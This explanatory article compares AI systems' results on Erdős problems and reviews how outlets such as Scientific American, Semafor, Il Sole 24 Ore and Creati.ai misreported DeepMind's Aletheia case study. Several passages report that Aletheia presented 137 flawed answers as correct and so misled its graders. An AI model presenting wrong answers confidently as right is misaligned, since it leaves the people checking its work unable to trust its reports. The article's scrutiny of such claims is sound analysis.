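That score excludes one of Astra's best results, a disproof of Erdős-1, because the proof cost 405 dollars, which was over the limit. The problem is about sets of n whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as the powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹. In 1931, when he was 18, Erdős asked whether N must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. He called this "perhaps my first serious problem". Astra proved that N can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ when n is large enough.

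Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports that further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five of 68 problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official test. The 3 percent is therefore the result of one attempt at a fixed price, not a limit on what the model can do.

The requirement to use Lean also lowers the score. Epoch AI gives the unit distance conjecture as an example. OpenAI's disproof was 18 pages of ordinary prose, but a later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep theorem that the prose version could cite. A model could find a correct argument for one of the 68 conjectures and still run out of money before it finished translating the argument into Lean.

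The table puts the four tests side by side.

| Test | Attempted | Answers offered | Correct, intended question | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | 700 problems | 212 | 13 | 1.9% |
| Aletheia, First Proof | 10 problems, two runs | 12 | 9 | 45% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 353 statements | 9 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős | 68 conjectures, up to 300 dollars each | 2 | 2 | 3% |

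Aletheia, AlphaProof Nexus and Astra have almost the same success rates on Erdős problems, but their achievements are quite different. Most of Aletheia's 13 answers were already in the literature, and several of AlphaProof Nexus's nine are parts or variants of a problem. Astra's two are conjectures, and Bloom thinks their solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found them. The systems differ far more in how many answers they offered, and in how much checking they left for mathematicians, than in their success rates.

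These rates also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them through the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

### Why the failure count was worth printing

The figure of 700 is the number of successes in OpenAI's release but the number of attempts in DeepMind's case study. Comparing the two would require knowing how many problems OpenAI's model tried. Terence Tao complained that laboratories announce successes and not failures, and Adamczewski and Bloom describe such announcements as "a numerator without a denominator".

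The Decoder needed DeepMind's count of flawed and misdirected answers to write its headline. The blog post of 11 February mentioned 700 problems and four solutions, so readers could calculate a success rate of 0.6 percent but not how often Aletheia had presented a wrong answer as right. Those two numbers would have been the same if Aletheia had given no answer to the other 696 problems. The fuller count shows that mathematicians had to reject 187 answers to find 13 good ones, which anyone considering using such a system needs to know.

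DeepMind was only partly open about Aletheia's failures. Feng and colleagues gave no comparable count for the wider test that led to several of their research papers, and described its low success rate only as their "anecdotal experience". For the Erdős problems they published everything, and got a headline about the agent being mostly wrong. A company that had published only the four new solutions would probably have got a more favorable headline, which gives other laboratories a reason to leave out their failures. But the December figures also gave the team a published failure rate to measure progress against, so when Aletheia did better on First Proof, they could call the result a promising increase in accuracy.

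## How other international media reported the results

The Decoder's headline focused on the 6.5 percent of Aletheia's answers that were right. Other outlets cited different figures from the same case study, usually the 13 problems "solved" or the four or five new solutions. Two articles from the week of DeepMind's blog post cited none of these figures because they covered AI and the Erdős problems in general.

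### Scientific American and Semafor

On 12 February 2026, the day after the blog post, Scientific American published an article by Joseph Howlett with the cautious headline "Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math? It depends". The title in its web address, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (2026), is more confident.

Howlett never names Aletheia and refers to its Erdős work only twice. He mentions Erdős-1089 in one sentence, and elsewhere notes that the mathematician Carlo Pagano worked on several of the problems with DeepMind, linking to the case study. The main figure, about 100 problems moved into the "solved" column with AI's help, comes from Terence Tao's wiki and covers every company's models. Howlett adds that in at least two cases a model found an original proof with little human input, but doesn't identify the problems, so they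 may or may not have been Aletheia's.

In the sentence about Erdős-1089, Howlett mistakenly credits Google's Gemini with finding the remark in a 1981 paper that answers the problem. According to Feng and colleagues, Aletheia produced its own proof without opening that paper, and the human checkers found the remark afterwards. The mistake is easy to make because the case study's abstract describes both rediscoveries and literature searches as "identification of previous solutions in the existing literature".

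The article quotes six mathematicians, none of whom gives a verdict on Aletheia. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called language models "useful research assistants" and thought it a mistake to dismiss them as search engines, since one had pointed him to a result he needed for a proof. But he said that most Erdős problems stand alone and that solving one may have no wider consequences. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, who had just written a paper with two other mathematicians and two Google researchers, said that Google's model "really did lead us to new ideas". Mehtaab Sawhney expected AI to change mathematics.

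Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto was the most critical: "Every individual result has been vastly overhyped by certain corners of the Internet." He also complained about "a huge amount of garbage", referring to the answers that people were circulating for the First Proof challenge. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the challenge's organisers, said that a model will come up with a solution 90 percent of the time and sound confident about it. However, Aletheia offered an answer to only 30 percent of the Erdős problems.

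Pagano, who had co-written the case study, said, "The Erdős problems are not great in some sense," and wanted to see AI tested on problems of broader interest. He had started a joint position at DeepMind that same week, and Sawhney was on leave to work for OpenAI. Howlett discloses both jobs but doesn't mention that Litt and Vakil had given DeepMind's team feedback on its work, for which Luong and Mirrokni thank them in the blog post. These connections don't seem to have made the comments more favorable, since Litt and Pagano were the least impressed of the six.

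Howlett wrote that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". That was reasonable given the evidence in February, but it stopped being so on 20 May, when OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine calls the disproof the first historically significant proof by an AI.

The next morning, the news site Semafor summarised Howlett's article in about 100 words as *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026), changing its meaning in several places. Howlett had written that AI helped to transfer about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly by searching the literature. Semafor wrote that AI helped to solve around 100 problems, "at first" by searching the literature. The words "at first" present literature search as an early phase that is now over, rather than as most of AI's help. Semafor also credited ChatGPT with the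 two original proofs, which Howlett had attributed to unnamed language models.

Several mathematicians had predicted to Howlett that 2026 would be the first year in which major journals accepted papers that openly used AI. Semafor's last sentence changed this to a prediction that AI would be a named contributor on mathematics papers, without mentioning journals or peer review. Papers naming AI as a contributor already existed, including Vakil's.

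Semafor's item does not mention Google or DeepMind, so its headline cannot count as praise for Aletheia. A few days later, the Financial Times' *From cats and dogs to Erdős* (2026) was also general, describing how OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic use advanced mathematics to show how capable their models are.

### Il Sole 24 Ore

The Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore covered the December run itself. The English version is headlined "Is AI ready for mathematics? Gemini put to the test with 700 unsolved problems", but its web address has "proves" in place of "put to the test". Anyone who saw only the link could have thought that Gemini had proved 700 open conjectures. The newspaper labels the English text as an AI translation, and the Italian word *prova* can mean "test" or "proof", so "proves" was probably a translation error. The English text also wrongly describes OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as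 a Google product.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *Is AI ready for mathematics?* opens with the largest available number, reporting that Gemini "managed to solve thirteen" of the problems. Several paragraphs later, the newspaper explains that two of the 13 answers were complete, two were partial, and the other nine concerned problems that somebody had already solved. This explanation is informative, but many readers of a news article stop before reaching that point.

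The article's phrase "few complete and original answers" refers to all the models that companies had tried on Bloom's list, including DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.5, not just Aletheia. The newspaper counts Aletheia's work among the exceptions.

Il Sole 24 Ore also reports difficulties that many shorter pieces left out, including the shortage of experts who can judge the answers and the risk of unconscious plagiarism. But it makes the same mistake as Howlett about Erdős-1089, and presents it as an example of Aletheia's ability to find hidden information in the literature. Aletheia did have this ability, but one of the five literature identifications would have been a better example.

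The article ends with Tao's November 2025 test of AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, on 67 problems in which a computer can search a well-defined set of possible answers and score each one. It matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in about 20 percent. Around the same time, Tao wrote that the most productive short-term use of AI in mathematics would be to speed up ordinary, time-consuming research tasks with medium-power tools, rather than to aim the strongest models at the hardest problems. He wrote this before Aletheia's run, so he wasn't commenting on its results, but searching old papers for answers to 700 obscure questions is a good example of the kind of task he described.

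### DeepLearning.AI's newsletter

The education company DeepLearning.AI used the smaller number in its newsletter article *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, which introduces the Erdős work as "four novel solutions". The article then gives nearly the whole breakdown, including the incorrect answers and the nine correct ones that were already known, so readers could work out how often Aletheia succeeded and how often it misled its graders.

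The newsletter still leaves out some qualifications. It doesn't mention that two of the four novel solutions answer only part of a problem. It also calls the Erdős problems "difficult-to-solve", although Feng and colleagues had concluded that the ones Aletheia resolved were obscure rather than difficult. The headline's "stubborn" is misleading too, because it implies that people had repeatedly tried and failed to solve these problems, and there is little sign that anyone had tried most of them.

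The newsletter also reports that Aletheia "did essentially all the work" in two of six papers. One is the paper on eigenweights, and the other is presumably the Erdős case study, since DeepMind's table rates the solutions in that study as autonomous. Aletheia did find those proofs alone, but the newsletter's description leaves out the weeks that mathematicians spent checking them.

The newsletter's closing comment is less careful than its earlier paragraphs. The editors say that fewer than 500 Erdős problems have been solved and marvel that AI helped with about 100 of them in half a year. This suggests that AI was responsible for about a fifth of all progress on the list, when most of its help was literature search.

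### The sites that announced 13 solved problems

On 8 February, three days before DeepMind's blog post, the technology site Creati.ai published *DeepMind's Aletheia AI Achieves Mathematical Milestone by Cracking 13 Erdős Problems*. The article's table contradicts the headline, listing two new solutions, three partial ones and eight that already existed. The first version of the case study had the same division, which the team corrected on 5 February.

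Creati.ai makes a more serious error about the checking. It reports that the system's internal critic reduced 200 candidates to 63 technically correct ones and passed these to human mathematicians. The mathematicians actually received 212 answers and found the flaws in 137 of them. The site therefore credits the system with checking, the job it did worst, and leaves out most of the human labour. It also reports, without naming them, that reviewing mathematicians called the proof of Erdős-1051 "elegant", whereas the authors called it "slightly non-trivial".

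*DeepMind's Back-to-Back Reveals*, a post by a blogger who signs as Editor J, also announces an agent that "solved 13 unsolved Erdos problems". Further down, it describes five as entirely new and eight as already published. It appeared after the blog post of 11 February, which gave the corrected number of four, but the abstract on the case study's web listing still gave five and eight. Editor J also quotes remarks that Sang-hyun Kim, a co-author of the study, made to the Korean news agency Yonhap. Kim said that "five or six" were genuinely novel, and that mathematicians want from AI "a whisper suggesting a path humans never thought to explore".

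Glitchwire got the count wrong in the other direction. In May it reported that Aletheia had "initially claimed nine" novel solutions, which shrank to four after external review. Nine was the team's private count before publication, and the public count fell only from five to four. The report gives the impression that the team made a large public claim and then withdrew it, when the team had made most of its corrections before publishing.

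### How "listed as open" became "unsolved"

Most of the misleading headlines give the number 13 correctly but misdescribe what it counts. For example, one of the 13 is Erdős-333, for which Aletheia found the 1977 paper by Erdős and Newman.

1. In their abstract, Feng and colleagues write that they "address 13 problems that were marked 'Open' in the database". This is accurate for Erdős-333. The database did mark it open, and pointing to the 1977 paper does address it.
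2. A writer shortens "marked 'Open' in the database" to "open". Luong and Mirrokni do this when they refer to "700 open problems" on Bloom's database. It looks harmless, and they still name the database, but the label now sounds like a fact about mathematics.
3. "Open" becomes "unsolved", as in the headline of Il Sole 24 Ore. Mathematicians normally use the two words interchangeably. For Erdős-333 the second is false, because the problem had been solved for 48 years.
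4. "Address" becomes "solve" or "crack". This verb covers finding a new proof, but it also suggests that Aletheia did mathematics on Erdős-333, when what it did was locate a paper.
5. "Unsolved" acquires a history. The Italian site TecnoAndroid writes that Aletheia proposed solutions to questions on which generations of mathematicians had worked without success. It gives no Erdős figures, so readers can't tell which questions it means.

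Each writer changed only a word or two, but by the fourth step a literature search was being described as the solution of an unsolved problem. The same sequence is less misleading for Erdős-1051, which was unsolved until Aletheia solved it. The figure "13 solved" is misleading because it counts both problems in the same total.

The fifth step also appeared in the New York Times. Metz's article *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can*, which the Australian site The Nightly republished, begins with elite mathematicians struggling for decades over Erdős's problems. The article is about a January proof by GPT-5.2 Pro that Harmonic's Aristotle verified, not Aletheia. But Metz later explains that some of the problems are easier than others and that the AI's solution resembled earlier human work. Tao told him that such a system "has so much background knowledge that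 it can fake actual understanding".

| Outlet | Date | Leading claim | Caveats kept | Caveats dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creati.ai | 8 February 2026 | 13 problems "cracked" | Eight solutions already existed; three were partial | Humans rejected 137 flawed answers; the new results were minor |
| Scientific American | 12 February 2026 | AI may transform mathematics (general coverage) | Mostly literature search; minor problems; much hype | Does not report Aletheia's figures |
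| Semafor | 13 February 2026 | AI "solves tens" of unsolved problems (general coverage) | Some literature search; two original proofs | Literature search was most of the work |
| The Decoder | February 2026 | "Mostly" wrong; 6.5 percent useful | Flawed and misdirected answers; solved problems elementary | Nine of the 13 already in print; no answer to 488 problems |
| Il Sole 24 Ore | Undated | 13 problems solved | Nine already solved; two partial; need for human checking | The authors' low rating of the new solutions |
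| DeepLearning.AI | Undated | Four novel solutions | Full count of wrong answers; nine already solved | Two of the four partial; problems obscure |
| Editor J | Undated, after 11 February | 13 unsolved problems solved | Eight already published | Some of the new solutions partial; problems obscure |
| TecnoAndroid | Undated | 95.1 percent on olympiad-level proofs | None about the Erdős problems | All the Erdős figures |

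TecnoAndroid and The Decoder reached opposite conclusions about Aletheia because they started from different tests. TecnoAndroid inferred from its score on olympiad-level problems that it is very rarely wrong. The Decoder started from the Erdős problems, where more than two-thirds of the answers that graders could judge were fundamentally flawed. A high score on competition problems, which have known solutions and careful wording, poorly predicted how Aletheia would do on Bloom's list.

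An accurate headline would not have been much longer than these. For example, "Google AI finds new answers to four minor Erdős problems and old answers to nine" would still need a note that two of the new answers are partial. But it separates the new answers from the old ones, which "13 solved" counts together.

### The case for the enthusiastic reports

The enthusiastic writers had some reason for their enthusiasm, since Aletheia found its four new solutions without any mathematical ideas from humans, and DeepMind had not built it specially for Erdős's questions. DeepLearning.AI's editors were interested mainly because Aletheia is a general system, whereas in most earlier work researchers used a language model to help them prove one particular theorem. On this view, it matters less that the four results were minor, because a few years earlier no such system could have produced even a minor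 one.

By January, GPT-5.2 Pro had already produced proofs of other open Erdős problems, with a little steering from its users. Because Aletheia and GPT-5.2 Pro come from competing companies, their results together are better evidence of a general advance than one system's results would have been.

Literature search also deserves more respect than people give it when they have just learned that "solved" meant finding an existing solution. Bloom told Metz that GPT-5's work in October was "surprising and useful", despite OpenAI's exaggerated announcement. One of the papers it found was in German, and Bloom said he would never have found it himself. Creati.ai, despite its errors, devotes a section to literature search and explains why it is valuable. Its suggestion that some of the proofs were in "non-digitized journals" can hardly be right, however, because the agent searches the web.

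The enthusiasts also predicted what would happen next more accurately. In January, Bloom had told Metz that he had seen no evidence of AI generating ideas that humans couldn't, and would be surprised if it did so soon. By 21 May, Castelvecchi (2026) was reporting in a Nature feature, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, that mathematicians had begun to see glimpses of original thought in AI's work on problems such as Erdős-1196, where a model had made surprising connections between subfields. The 13 answers Creati.ai was describing gave little support to its forecast of a rapid acceleration in discovery, but the forecast looked much better after the unit distance result and the hundreds of proofs that OpenAI released in October.
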